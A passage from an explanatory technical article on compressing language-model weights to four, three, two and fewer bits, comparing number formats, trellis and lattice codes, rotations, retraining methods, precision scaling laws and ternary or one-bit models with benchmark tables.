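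Each value in the toy code takes one bit but comes from a set of four. Consecutive values share a bit, so only two of the four can follow any given value. The encoder therefore has to search for the stream with the smallest total error, using the Viterbi algorithm. The algorithm keeps only the best path to each combination at every step, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. QTIP reads 16 bits at a time, which gives 65,536 combinations. At two bits per value, its error is 0.069, compared with 0.089 for QuIP#'s lattice and 0.118 for Lloyd–Max. The lower limit at that bit width is 0.0625.

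Balın compared formats and codes at about four bits on the same Gaussian data:

| Format or code | Storage bits | Effective bits | Wasted bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 | 4 | 3.14 | 0.86 |
| FP4 | 4 | 3.15 | 0.85 |
| Lloyd–Max | 4 | 3.36 | 0.64 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 3.16 | 1.09 |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 3.39 | 1.11 |
| Lattice (QuIP#) | 4 | 3.44 | 0.56 |
| Nested lattice (NestQuant) | 4.25 | 3.89 | 0.36 |
| Trellis (QTIP, 1MAD version) | 4 | 3.86 | 0.14 |
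| Trellis (CPTC) | 4 | 3.93 | 0.07 |

CPTC is Balın's own code, and Amazon has built it into its Trainium 4 chip, so Balın has an interest in the outcome of the comparison. But the Lloyd–Max figures match those of Ann and colleagues, and the two-bit QTIP result matches the one QTIP's developers published.

### What a better code could save

NVFP4 delivers about 3.39 effective bits. A joint code that wastes 0.07 bits could match its error with 3.39 + 0.07 = 3.46 storage bits instead of 4.5, so the chip would read 23% less weight data. In the earlier example with 69 billion weights, the weights would shrink from 39 to 30 gigabytes. A decode step would take about 6.9 milliseconds instead of 8.2. That saves 16% rather than 23% because the cache stays the same size.

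The 23% saving is slightly optimistic for the current CPTC, because its decoder accepts only whole numbers of bits. A model would have to mix three-bit and four-bit weights, and the three-bit ones would contribute most of the error. Based on the measured errors, this mix would need an average of about 3.62 bits to match NVFP4, a saving of 20%. Giving four bits to the most sensitive weights could recover some of the difference.

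Better codes can bring little further improvement. No code can match NVFP4's error on Gaussian data with fewer than 3.39 bits per value. At three bits, the least possible error is 1.7 times NVFP4's, and at two bits it is 6.9 times. A model stored at three bits or fewer therefore has to tolerate more error in its weights, or be trained to.

The saving also applies only to compressed storage, because the chip has to decode a joint code into ordinary numbers before multiplying. In native three-bit arithmetic, values without block scales could reach 2.43 effective bits at best, with 3.8 times NVFP4's error. Rounding the activations also adds error. Savkin and colleagues cite a separate bound for products in which both factors have $K$ bits. This bound is nearly twice $4^{-K}$ when $K$ is at least two.

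### Making weights Gaussian with a rotation

All of these comparisons assume Gaussian values. Real weights have a roughly bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails, according to *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026). Most of the joint codes above therefore use a random rotation as a preprocessing step.

The software multiplies the weight matrix $W$ by a rotation matrix on each side and quantizes the result, $UWV^\top$. At run time, the chip rotates the activations $x$ with $V$, multiplies them by the stored weights and rotates the result back:

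$$U^\top (UWV^\top)(Vx) = Wx.$$

Without quantization, the rotation would leave the output unchanged. But each entry of the rotated matrix is a weighted sum of all the original entries, and sums of many small contributions tend to follow a bell curve.

QuIP# uses the Hadamard transform for this, as NVIDIA does in four-bit training. Apart from an overall scale, a Hadamard matrix contains only +1 and −1, so rotating a list of $n$ numbers takes roughly $n \log_2 n$ additions and subtractions and no multiplications. Random sign flips beforehand make the weights unlikely to line up with the matrix's pattern. Storing the signs adds less than 0.01 bits per weight.

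Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025) proved in *TurboQuant* that randomly rotating any input and then rounding its values one at a time keeps the expected error to at most about 2.7 times $4^{-K}$. They also proved that no quantizer can beat $4^{-K}$ on the worst inputs.

According to Jokar, the large mixture-of-experts models released in 2025 and 2026 do not rotate their four-bit weights. One reason may be the added computation at run time, since software can merge only some rotations into neighbouring layers in advance and the chip has to compute the rest for every token. Jokar also reports that, on MXFP4, rotating within each block improves accuracy while applying one fixed rotation across all blocks ruins it, but does not explain why.

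Block scales are worth the bits they use when weights are unrotated and have outliers, as Balın also notes. The figure of 1.11 wasted bits for NVFP4 therefore applies to Gaussian data, and the saving over a released NVFP4 model could be larger or smaller than 23%.

### From weight error to model error

Equal errors in two weights can have very different effects on the model, because some weights multiply much larger activations than others. Quantization software therefore usually tries to minimize the error in a layer's output, $\|(\hat{W} - W)x\|^2$, where $W$ is the original weight matrix, $\hat{W}$ is the rounded one, and $x$ is the layer's input when the model runs on sample text.

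*XOR-TRELLIS* (Que, Elkayam and colleagues, 2026) reports the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B stored at about two bits per weight. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. An ordinary trellis code without rotation scored 8.69, and QTIP with rotation scored 8.48. The paper's own trellis code, which doesn't use rotation but penalizes errors more where the model is more sensitive to them, scored 8.00. Rotation may help partly because it evens out the model's sensitivity to errors in different weights, which makes plain squared error a better measure of the harm they do.

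When the rotation and rounding method stay the same and only the code changes, effective bits predict the damage to the model well. Balın tested this on Llama 3.1 by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the quantized and original models' next-token probabilities, which is zero if they are identical. In the 70-billion-parameter model, each additional effective bit cut the divergence by a factor of about four, the same factor as for the squared error. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the factor fell from eight near two bits to three near four bits. Of any two of the three codes tested, the one with more effective bits had the lower divergence at every bit width. Similarly, *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) found that for models trained in a compressed format, the format's error on random Gaussian data closely tracks how much capacity the model keeps.

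The factor of four may not hold for newer models. In a single run on Qwen3.8-27B, which uses a different kind of attention in most of its layers, removing one stored bit multiplied the divergence by only 1.9 to 2.5. A higher divergence also doesn't always mean much worse answers. Going from four bits to three with CPTC quadrupled the divergence of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 0.0095 to 0.0387, but its average score on five standard benchmarks fell only from 71.3% to 70.5%.

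## Three-bit and two-bit weights

At three or two bits, even an ideal code makes larger errors in Gaussian weights than NVFP4 does. How much accuracy a model loses depends mainly on whether it is retrained. Without retraining, a rounded model usually loses little accuracy at four bits, noticeably more at three, and often nearly all of it at two. Retrained two-bit models are far better, but they still do worse than the originals on hard problems.

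### Rounding a finished model

The simplest form of post-training quantization is round-to-nearest, which rounds every weight on its own. Two common methods use sample text to do better. GPTQ rounds one column of a weight matrix at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to make up for the error so far. AWQ uses activation sizes to identify and protect the most important weights.

*QUASAR* (2026) gives scores for all three methods on the same fine-tuned model, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. The model averaged 46.1% before its weights were rounded.

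| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 40.8% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| AWQ | 42.5% | 28.5% | 0.5% |
| GPTQ | 44.1% | 36.5% | 0.6% |

The choice of method matters little at four bits but a great deal at three bits. At two bits, all three methods fail. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the original model scored 83.8%, and the GPTQ versions scored 81.7%, 71.0% and 2.1% at four, three and two bits. Perplexity is a poor indicator of this collapse, since it only roughly doubled for the two-bit GPTQ model, from 1.59 to 3.12.

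Rounding weights to three bits lowers accuracy mostly on harder problems. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports scores for a reasoning model rounded with GPTQ. Three-bit weights lowered the model's score by one point on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems (91.1% to 90.1%), and by 15.6 points on AIME (45.6% to 30.0%). Four-bit weights did not lower the AIME score.

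The three-bit model also wrote longer answers, averaging about 11,000 tokens, compared with 9,600 at four bits and 9,000 for the original model. If both formats use a quarter of a bit per weight for scales, an accelerator reads 24% less weight data per token at three bits than at four. Because the answers are 15% longer, it reads only about 12% less per answer. A penalty that shortened the three-bit answers by 12–13% did not lower average accuracy, so some of the extra reasoning was unnecessary.

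Plain rounding to two bits can reduce a model's accuracy to near chance. *ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of bit widths by researchers at Meta, reports two-bit results for LLaMA-3 8B on five multiple-choice tests, where random guessing would average 35%. Round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ scored between 35.7% and 36.1%, compared with 74.6% for the original model. These three versions used one scale per channel of weights, which is much coarser than one for every 16 or 32 weights. AQLM, which codes groups of weights together, scored 64.1% at almost the same size. Joint codes can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy without extensive retraining, although the remaining loss of 10.5 points is still large.

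Larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded to two bits. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, tested the smallest two-bit files others had published for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On MATH-500, the files for the 1.7-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models scored 1.0%, 35.2% and 85.2%, while all three original models score above 91%. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with 17.2% for a two-bit Qwen3-8B and 65.0% for a two-bit Qwen3-32B. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, the two-bit Qwen3-32B lost less than half a point.

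### Two-bit models often fail to finish

Many of the wrong answers come from reasoning that doesn't finish. Sukthanker and Cameron counted an answer as correct only if the model finished its reasoning first. The original Qwen3-1.7B finished 99.2% of the time on MATH-500. Their own two-bit versions, after some retraining, finished 55% to 88% of the time, and the published two-bit files 47% to 56%. Their two-bit versions at 14 billion parameters finished more than 96% of the time.

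*Right On Q* (2026) reports that in many of these cases the model repeats the same sentence or calculation again and again. The full-precision Qwen3-1.7B never did this on MATH-500, but two-bit versions retrained on a fixed set of answers did it on 11.4% to 54.0% of the questions. Retraining the two-bit model on answers it had generated itself lowered the rate to 2.4%, probably because the training text was then closer to what the model writes in use, including the effects of its own errors.

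This kind of failure is partly reversible. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, targeted interventions raised the two-bit Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 76.2%, so the rounded weights must have kept much of the ability that had seemed lost.

Perplexity and multiple-choice tests alone are weak evidence that a two-bit model is nearly as good as the original. One of Sukthanker and Cameron's retrained two-bit models had a perplexity of 16.54 on Wikipedia text, slightly better than the original's 16.67, partly because the training data included Wikipedia. But it solved only 43.0% of the MATH-500 problems, while the original solved 91.2%. When they left out steps of their method, the average on seven multiple-choice and word-prediction tests changed by about a point, but the MATH-500 score fell to between 28.4% and 37.0%.

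### What retraining changes

Quantization-aware training can adjust the weights whose rounding harms the model most. Liu and colleagues compared this kind of training at 1 to 4 bits on models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters.

They first tested how to divide 100 billion tokens of training between full precision and then rounded weights, using a 125-million-parameter model. The best split was about 90% full precision and 10% rounded at almost every width. Training with rounded weights from the start was worse, and so was rounding only after training.

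The 90/10 split is not a rule for large models. For LLaMA-3 8B, retraining on 30 billion tokens was enough, about 0.2% of the tokens Meta used to train it. The learning rate, which sets how large each update is, can also reverse the result. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (Veldanda, 2026) repeated the comparison on tiny models of about 60,000 parameters. The 90/10 schedule beat low-bit training from the start only when the second stage used about ten times the peak learning rate of the first. At a conventional fine-tuning rate, it was 15.3% worse.

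Liu and colleagues also found that retraining had different effects at three bits and at two. At three and four bits, it stopped helping after about 10 billion tokens, and the weights changed by 10–20% in total magnitude. At two bits and below, it kept helping until about 30 billion tokens, and the weights changed by about 40%. They hypothesize that retraining at three bits or more only compensates for rounding errors, while retraining at lower widths must rebuild part of what the model had learned.

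The evidence for rebuilding is suggestive at best. In the main experiments, the narrower models trained for three times as many steps at twice the initial learning rate, so their weights had more opportunity to change. A coarser format also requires a larger change to move a weight from one representable value to the next. Sukthanker and Cameron, who chose the initial two-bit values more carefully, found that a long retraining run changed only 6.4% of the stored values, each by a single step.

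The set of representable values matters more at two bits than at four. Ordinary two-bit integers are −2, −1, 0 and 1, so only one value is positive. Liu and colleagues instead used −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a scale learned during training. Their two-bit LLaMA-3 8B averaged 71.2% on the five multiple-choice tests, 3.4 points below the original. The best earlier retraining method had lost 9.1 points. *Pushing the Envelope of LLM Inference with Ultra-Low-Bit Quantized Models* (Georganas, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2025) likewise puts recent retrained models at two bits or less within 5–10% of full precision. These comparisons rely heavily on perplexity and short answers, so they probably understate the loss on long reasoning.

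### How well retrained two-bit models reason

*ThinkBit* is the most direct test of this. Sukthanker and Cameron of Microsoft stored each weight as a small integer, with one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights. Their method first divides the bits among the layers according to each layer's sensitivity, then searches for good integers. Next it adjusts the scales with the integers fixed, and finally it retrains the integers as well.

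Adjusting the scales alone raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 14.8% to 47.5%. The typical scale moved by only 6%, and the squared error of the weights hardly changed, but errors in different layers offset each other better. Effective bits, which measure only the error in the weights, would have shown no gain.

A "two-bit" model of this kind contains few two-bit weights. In the main layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 75% of the weights were ternary, 19% had three bits and only 6% had two. This is because the two-bit integers are not balanced around zero, so their error on Gaussian data is 0.150 of the variance, not much below the 0.190 of ternary weights. Three-bit integers have an error of only 0.041, so a mixture of ternary and three-bit weights is slightly better than two bits everywhere at the same average size. The best possible set of four values has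 an error of 0.1175, so two-bit weights would probably be chosen more often if their values were balanced.

For the final models, the researchers added complete reasoning traces to the retraining data, which made a large difference. The 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 28.8% to 46.9%. The final results were:

| Qwen3 model | Size, original → two-bit | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
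| 1.7B | 3.44 → 0.52 GB | 91.2% → 73.0% | 41.4% → 12.3% |
| 8B | 16.4 → 2.08 GB | 96.9% → 92.2% | 71.2% → 46.9% |
| 14B | 29.5 → 3.74 GB | 97.5% → 94.8% | 73.6% → 57.7% |

The 14-billion-parameter model lost less than three points on MATH-500 but almost 16 on AIME. Much of the damage may not show up on a test where the original model already scores close to the maximum.

Retraining methods are still improving. *QUASAR*'s method produced the only two-bit model in its comparison that scored higher than the base model had before fine-tuning, an average of 24.2%. Lei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *E8-QAT*, trained two-bit weights on the E8 lattice, so that each group of eight weights shares a code. With the same data and training schedule, this improved on the best earlier method by 2.03% on an instruction-following test and by 1.51% on a coding test.

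### More weights or more bits

The same amount of memory holds twice as many weights at two bits as at four. Finding the best width therefore requires comparing a larger two-bit model with a smaller four-bit one, as well as measuring how much each model loses from quantization.

The first large study of the trade-off between the number of weights and the bits used for each favoured four bits. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to between three and eight bits without retraining. For a fixed total number of bits in the model, four bits per weight almost always gave the best accuracy. At three bits, the accuracy lost to rounding outweighed the gain from having more weights.

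Two years later, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed a formula for models that train with rounded weights. They treated a model with $N$ weights at $P$ bits as a smaller full-precision model with

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\left(1 - e^{-P/\gamma}\right)$$

weights. The constant $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The loss after training on $D$ tokens is then

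$$L = A\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta} + E,$$

where $E$ is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data are, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The first term falls as the model grows, and the second as it trains on more data.

The actual fit also shifts the exponent. With the published constants, the effective share of the weights is $1 - e^{0.30 - P/2.67}$, or about 70% at four bits, 56% at three and 36% at two. The paper's notation is unclear about the sign of the shift, but only the sign used here reproduces its other results.

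Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, fitted the same formula again with a better format. They gave every 64 weights their own scale and chose the representable values to match the distribution of the weights. Their $\gamma$ was 3.32, with no shift. The table applies both fits to 4 gigabytes of weights:

| Bits per weight | Weights that fit | Effective weights, Kumar and colleagues | Effective weights, Maskey and colleagues |
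|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.0 billion | 3.7 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 4 | 8.0 billion | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 3 | 10.7 billion | 6.0 billion | 6.3 billion |
| 2 | 16.0 billion | 5.7 billion | 7.2 billion |

The two fits nearly agree at four and eight bits. At two bits they differ by a quarter, and with the older constants the best width is just under three bits. But Kumar and colleagues didn't train any models with two-bit weights, so the two-bit entry in their column is an extrapolation.

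The steady rise in the last column comes partly from the formula. Without a shift, halving the bits removes less than half of each weight's effective capacity, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The formula therefore favours the fewest bits regardless of the data, which determine only the size of the advantage.

Maskey and colleagues tested the prediction by training three models of about 7.8 gigabytes each, with 4 billion weights at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine of twelve tests. It scored higher on one coding test (42.7% against 36.0%) but lower on GSM8K (45.3% against 48.5%). All three were trained on 150 billion tokens, so the 1-bit model used about 2.6 times as much training compute as the 4-bit one. It also had only about five training tokens per weight, far fewer than most released models. Although the two models take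 up the same memory, the 1-bit model was slower for a single user, producing 61 tokens per second compared with 79 for the 4-bit model.

Liu and colleagues also found that widths below four bits gave more accuracy for the same model size. For example, a two-bit model with a billion parameters scored 1.8 points higher than a four-bit model with 600 million, and used less memory. Ternary, two-bit and three-bit weights performed about equally well.

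Retraining is probably the main reason this contradicts the 2022 result. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer rounded finished models without retraining them, and the damage from doing so grows fastest at three bits and below. Liu and colleagues let the weights adapt, and also used learned scales and sets of values designed for each bit width. The 2022 study tested models with up to 176 billion parameters, while the newer one stopped at 8 billion. Larger models tend to tolerate rounding better, so size alone would favor low-bit weights in the 2022 study. The older models had also trained on far fewer tokens per weight, which, if anything, should have made them easier to round.

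The newer result may not hold for hard reasoning. The two-bit Qwen3-14B from *ThinkBit* takes up 3.74 gigabytes and scores 57.7% on AIME. Qwen3-8B at 4.25 bits per weight would take up about 4.4 gigabytes, or 17% more. The 16-bit Qwen3-8B scores 71.2%, so four-bit rounding would have to lower its score by more than 13 points to match the two-bit model's. That is unlikely, since GPTQ and AWQ lowered AIME scores by between zero and 2.3 points at four bits in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. Among smaller models, Sukthanker and Cameron found that an 8-bit Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.0% on MATH-500 at 0.64 gigabytes, while their two-bit 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% at 0.52 gigabytes.

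### Do the scaling laws imply a hardware floor?

Kumar and colleagues warned that training formats might have to stop narrowing before they go below four bits. They calculated that at four bits a model would need more than four times as many weights to reach the same loss. They estimated that the best width for training is 7 to 8 bits.

These figures apply to rounding the weights, activations and key-value cache together. With the same constants, rounding only the weights to four bits would require only about 1.4 times as many, because most of the estimated harm comes from the activations. The warning therefore applies mainly to native arithmetic, not to compressed storage, where the activations can stay at higher precision.

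The number format also matters. The fits come from integers with one scale per channel of weights and one for a whole matrix of activations, which is far coarser than the one scale per small block in current formats. NVIDIA measured a slight increase in loss when it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in NVFP4, which would be hard to reconcile with a fourfold penalty.

*Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) interprets the agreement among several earlier studies as an empirical floor at about 3.5 to 4 bits, below which a model loses information. In its own experiment, the width of each group of weights was learned during training. The widths averaged 1.78 bits, with 69% of the groups at one bit. Training penalized the total number of bits, so the average reflects the strength of that penalty as well as the precision the weights required. Still, the result suggests that a floor for uniform widths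 need not apply to mixed widths.

A second formula from Kumar and colleagues seemed more threatening, because it concerned rounding after training. For a model with $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens, they estimated the increase in loss as

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{0.51}}{N^{0.34}}\,e^{-P/0.59}.$$

Each bit removed multiplies the damage from rounding by about 5.4, and ten times as many training tokens multiply it by about 3.2. By this formula, training on 28 times as much data increases the damage as much as removing one bit. Past some point, more training would make the rounded model worse. If the formula held generally, four-bit rounding would become less useful as developers trained on more data, and three-bit rounding would fail sooner.

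In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) later attributed much of the damage from rounding to the learning rate instead. They rounded hundreds of intermediate versions of open models to three and four bits. The models had up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion training tokens. During most of SmolLM3's training, the learning rate was constant and the damage from four-bit rounding barely grew over trillions of tokens. The damage rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end.

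The researchers then trained 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at different points, and found similar damage in all of them. With Kumar and colleagues' gradual schedule, the damage grew with the amount of data, as in the original study. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in the 160-million one. Higher learning rates reduced the damage, as did averaging the weights of several versions. A likely explanation is that lowering the learning rate leaves the weights in a narrower valley of the loss, where a small change to them raises the loss more.

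The amount of training data may still matter somewhat. Kumar and colleagues tried a different schedule on their 30-million-parameter model and found that the damage still grew with more tokens. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' evidence comes from much larger models, and it suggests that developers can make a model easier to round without training it on less data.

Current frontier models are mostly outside the range of the original experiments. Kumar and colleagues fitted their formulas to models with 30 to 220 million parameters and at most 26 billion training tokens, then checked some predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Their ratio of tokens to weights reached about 1,000, while Llama-3-8B's is about 2,000. Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, has a ratio of about 36, which is within the tested range, but it has 2,500 times as many weights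 as the largest fitted model. It is also a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The fitted models use all of theirs, so it is unclear which weight count to use in the formulas. The later study covers much larger models but does not include two-bit rounding.

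## Ternary and one-bit weight models

Some models use weights of fewer than two bits, either ternary (−1, 0 or +1) or one-bit, also called binary (−1 or +1). These weights save memory, and they interest chip designers because a chip can multiply by them without a multiplier. Microsoft researchers popularized the idea with *BitNet* (2023), which used binary weights. A few months later, *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ternary BitNet b1.58.

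### How a ternary model learns

Training changes each weight by a tiny amount at every step, which is impossible if the weight can only be −1, 0 or +1. The training software therefore keeps a master copy of the weights in full precision and computes ternary weights from it at each step. In BitNet b1.58 it first takes the mean absolute value $\gamma$ of all the master weights in a matrix. Then it divides each weight $w$ by $\gamma$ and rounds the result to the nearest permitted value:

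$$t = \max(-1, \min(1, \text{round}(w/\gamma))).$$

The eight example weights from earlier, arranged as a matrix with two rows, have a mean absolute value of 0.454. Dividing by it and rounding gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.11 & -0.42 & 0.07 & 0.98 \\ -0.27 & 1.20 & -0.02 & 0.56 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the input activations are 50, −20, 90 and 30. For the first output, the chip skips 50, subtracts −20, skips 90 and adds 30 to get 50. For the second, it subtracts 50, adds −20, skips 90 and adds 30 to get −40. It then multiplies each output once by $\gamma$ to restore the scale, which gives 22.7 and −18.2. The original weights would give 49.6 and −22.5. The mean squared error of the ternary weights is 0.112, about 24 times that of FP4.

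Errors of this size would ruin a model that had already been trained, but here the model trains with them. The software computes the loss using the ternary weights and must then update the master weights. Rounding is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so using its true gradient would leave the master weights unchanged. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, is to compute the gradient for each ternary weight and apply it directly to the corresponding master weight, as if no rounding had taken place.

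If the gradients raise the weight of −0.27 by 0.01 per step while the others stay the same, its ternary value stays at −1 for four steps. At the fifth step the master weight reaches −0.22, less than half of $\gamma$ in magnitude, and the ternary weight changes to 0. Without the master copy, the first four updates would have been lost. After training, only the ternary weights and the scales are needed to run the model. Further training requires the master weights, which is why the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB released them separately as *BitCPM-CANN-8B-unquantized*.

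Dividing weights by their mean absolute value before rounding is less accurate than using the best ternary values. On Gaussian weights, its error is 0.26 of the variance, compared with 0.19. It also rounds 31% of those weights to zero. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) reports that the share of zeros ranges from 30% to 51% across 29 real ternary models, so a chip that can skip zeros could leave out a third to a half of the additions.

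The BitNet recipe keeps activations at 8 bits, with one scale per token. Narrower activations would save less than they do in models that need multipliers, because adding 8-bit integers already takes little hardware. Activations are also a small part of what the chip reads from memory during decode. Narrowing them would be riskier too, since the 255 levels of an 8-bit format handle outliers much better than the 15 of a 4-bit one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAT-Q*, found that ternary models performed about as well with 8-bit activations as with unrounded ones.

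When training the ternary models in *Spectra*, Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues (2024) reduced the peak learning rate halfway through and removed weight decay, a penalty on large weights, two thirds of the way through. In a test on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, making both changes gave the lowest loss. They left the embeddings and the output layer at 16 bits, as BitNet b1.58 does with its embeddings.

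Ternary and one-bit weights don't make training more efficient, because the software still stores and updates full-precision weights and also has to round them. On Huawei's Ascend processors, training ran at 148 trillion operations per second per chip with ternary rounding and 155 trillion without it, according to OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-3B*.

### Ternary models up to 8 billion parameters

The cleanest comparisons are between a ternary model and a 16-bit model of the same size. Ma and colleagues trained both kinds on 100 billion tokens in 2024. OpenBMB trained its four BitCPM-CANN models with ternary rounding and then distillation, and compared them with its own 16-bit MiniCPM4 models. The two groups used different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

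| Parameters | Developer | 16-bit average | Ternary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | Microsoft | 45.5 | 44.3 |
| 1.3 billion | Microsoft | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| 3 billion | Microsoft | 49.7 | 50.2 |
| 0.5 billion | OpenBMB | 57.7 | 52.0 |
| 1 billion | OpenBMB | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| 3 billion | OpenBMB | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| 8 billion | OpenBMB | 81.3 | 77.8 |

In Microsoft's results, the gap between ternary and 16-bit models closes at 3 billion parameters, including in perplexity (9.91 versus 10.04). A 3-billion-parameter BitNet trained on 2 trillion tokens also scored slightly higher (74.3 versus 73.2) than StableLM-3B, a 16-bit model trained on the same number of tokens with the same data recipe.

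OpenBMB's 8-billion-parameter ternary model does not follow this trend. It lost 3.5 points, more than the 3-billion-parameter model. The loss was 1.7 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but 5.8 on GSM8K and 7.3 on a corrected version of MMLU.

Spectra is the most systematic of these studies. Kaushal and colleagues trained nine sizes from 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters, each in ternary and in 16 bits, on the same 300 billion tokens. They also rounded the 16-bit models to three, four, six and eight bits with GPTQ. The validation losses fit the curves

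$$L_{\text{ternary}} = \frac{185}{N^{0.26}} + 1.76, \qquad L_{\text{16-bit}} = \frac{159}{N^{0.26}} + 1.67,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. Kaushal and colleagues conclude that the difference becomes insignificant in large models. Their own constants don't support that. The fitted gap is 8% at 3.9 billion parameters and 6% at 330 billion, and it can never fall below 5.4%, because the two constants at the end differ. For comparison, NVIDIA estimated a gap of about a third of a percent for training Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in NVFP4.

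The 3.9-billion-parameter ternary model had a higher loss on most web text than its 16-bit counterpart, but it was competitive with that model on common-sense and knowledge benchmarks and beat its four-bit version. Multiple-choice tests may be too coarse to show the difference at this size, and every model did poorly on one of the reasoning tests.

It is unclear why Microsoft found no gap at 3 billion parameters and Spectra found one at 3.9 billion. Microsoft trained its models on about 33 tokens per parameter, compared with 77 for Spectra's largest, so Microsoft's ternary models may not have reached the limit of what their weights could store. Microsoft also used its own reproduction of Meta's LLaMA design as the 16-bit baseline, and a better-tuned one might have scored higher.

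Kaushal and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect ternary weights to suit large models. They fitted Gaussians to the weights of their 16-bit models and found that the entropy, $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, falls as models grow, which they take to mean that fewer bits are enough. This argument is weak because the entropy depends only on the standard deviation $\sigma$, so it falls whenever the weights become smaller. A scale factor already accounts for that change, and the rounding error relative to the variance stays the same.

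*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known ternary release, a 2-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 54.2 over 16 tests, while Alibaba's 16-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 55.2. Without embeddings, the ternary model takes up 0.4 gigabytes and the Qwen model 2.6. The ternary model scored slightly higher on GSM8K (58.4 against 56.8) but clearly lower on MMLU (53.2 against 60.3), MATH-500 (43.4 against 53.0) and coding (38.4 against 50.6).

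### PrismML's Bonsai models

Most of the larger ternary models are converted from already trained models. The start-up PrismML, for example, built the 27-billion-parameter models in its Bonsai family from Alibaba's Qwen models. According to PrismML's *Concentrating intelligence*, Ternary Bonsai 2 27B retains 98.2% of the performance of the full-precision Qwen3.8 27B and takes up 5.9 gigabytes.

That size implies 5.9 × 8 / 27 = 1.75 bits per weight, which is exactly what ternary weights need when five are packed into each byte (1.625 bits in practice) and every 128 weights share a 16-bit scale (another 0.125). The files that people run may be larger. PrismML's first ternary 27-billion-parameter model nominally uses 1.71 bits per weight, but its file is about 7.2 gigabytes according to the model card *Bonsai 27B gguf*, or 2.13 bits per weight, probably because its format gives each ternary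 weight two full bits. Unlike most ternary models, it also has ternary embeddings and a ternary output layer, according to *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, so these figures describe nearly the whole model.

The 98.2% is PrismML's own figure, and nobody else seems to have published a test of Bonsai 2 yet. A small drop in score can also mean a much larger percentage increase in mistakes. For the first version, *Ternary Bonsai 27B*, a page from Together AI, a cloud company that hosts the model, gives 95% retention and an average score of 80.49 over 15 benchmarks. The original model must then have averaged about 84.7, so the error rate rose from about 15% to 19.5%, an increase of over a quarter. If Bonsai 2 starts from a similar score, 98.2% retention would mean about a tenth more mistakes.

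### One-bit weights

Binary weights need 0.58 fewer bits each than ternary weights, but they have no zero, so every input counts with the same strength. On Gaussian weights, the best binary rounding has nearly twice the error of the best ternary rounding. Kaushal and colleagues also trained binary models, which did worse than the ternary ones at every parameter count and every size in bits. Microsoft's researchers added the zero because it lets a model exclude an input.

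People still build binary models. PrismML offers one-bit versions of its 8- and 27-billion-parameter models. With a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, the larger one needs 1.125 bits per weight, or about 3.8 gigabytes. Maskey and colleagues' one-bit model also beat a four-bit model that used the same amount of memory on most tests. Their finer scales may be part of the reason, since Spectra used only one scale for a whole matrix, or a few when several GPUs shared the matrix.

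### Training from scratch or converting a finished model

The cost of a ternary model varies by a factor of millions, depending on how much its developers retrain.

| Model or method | Starting point | Tokens used for the ternary weights |
|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | Random weights | 4 trillion |
| BitCPM4 | Finished or partly trained model | About 400 billion |
| Tequila | Finished model | 10 billion |
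| Ternix-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | About 0.7 billion |
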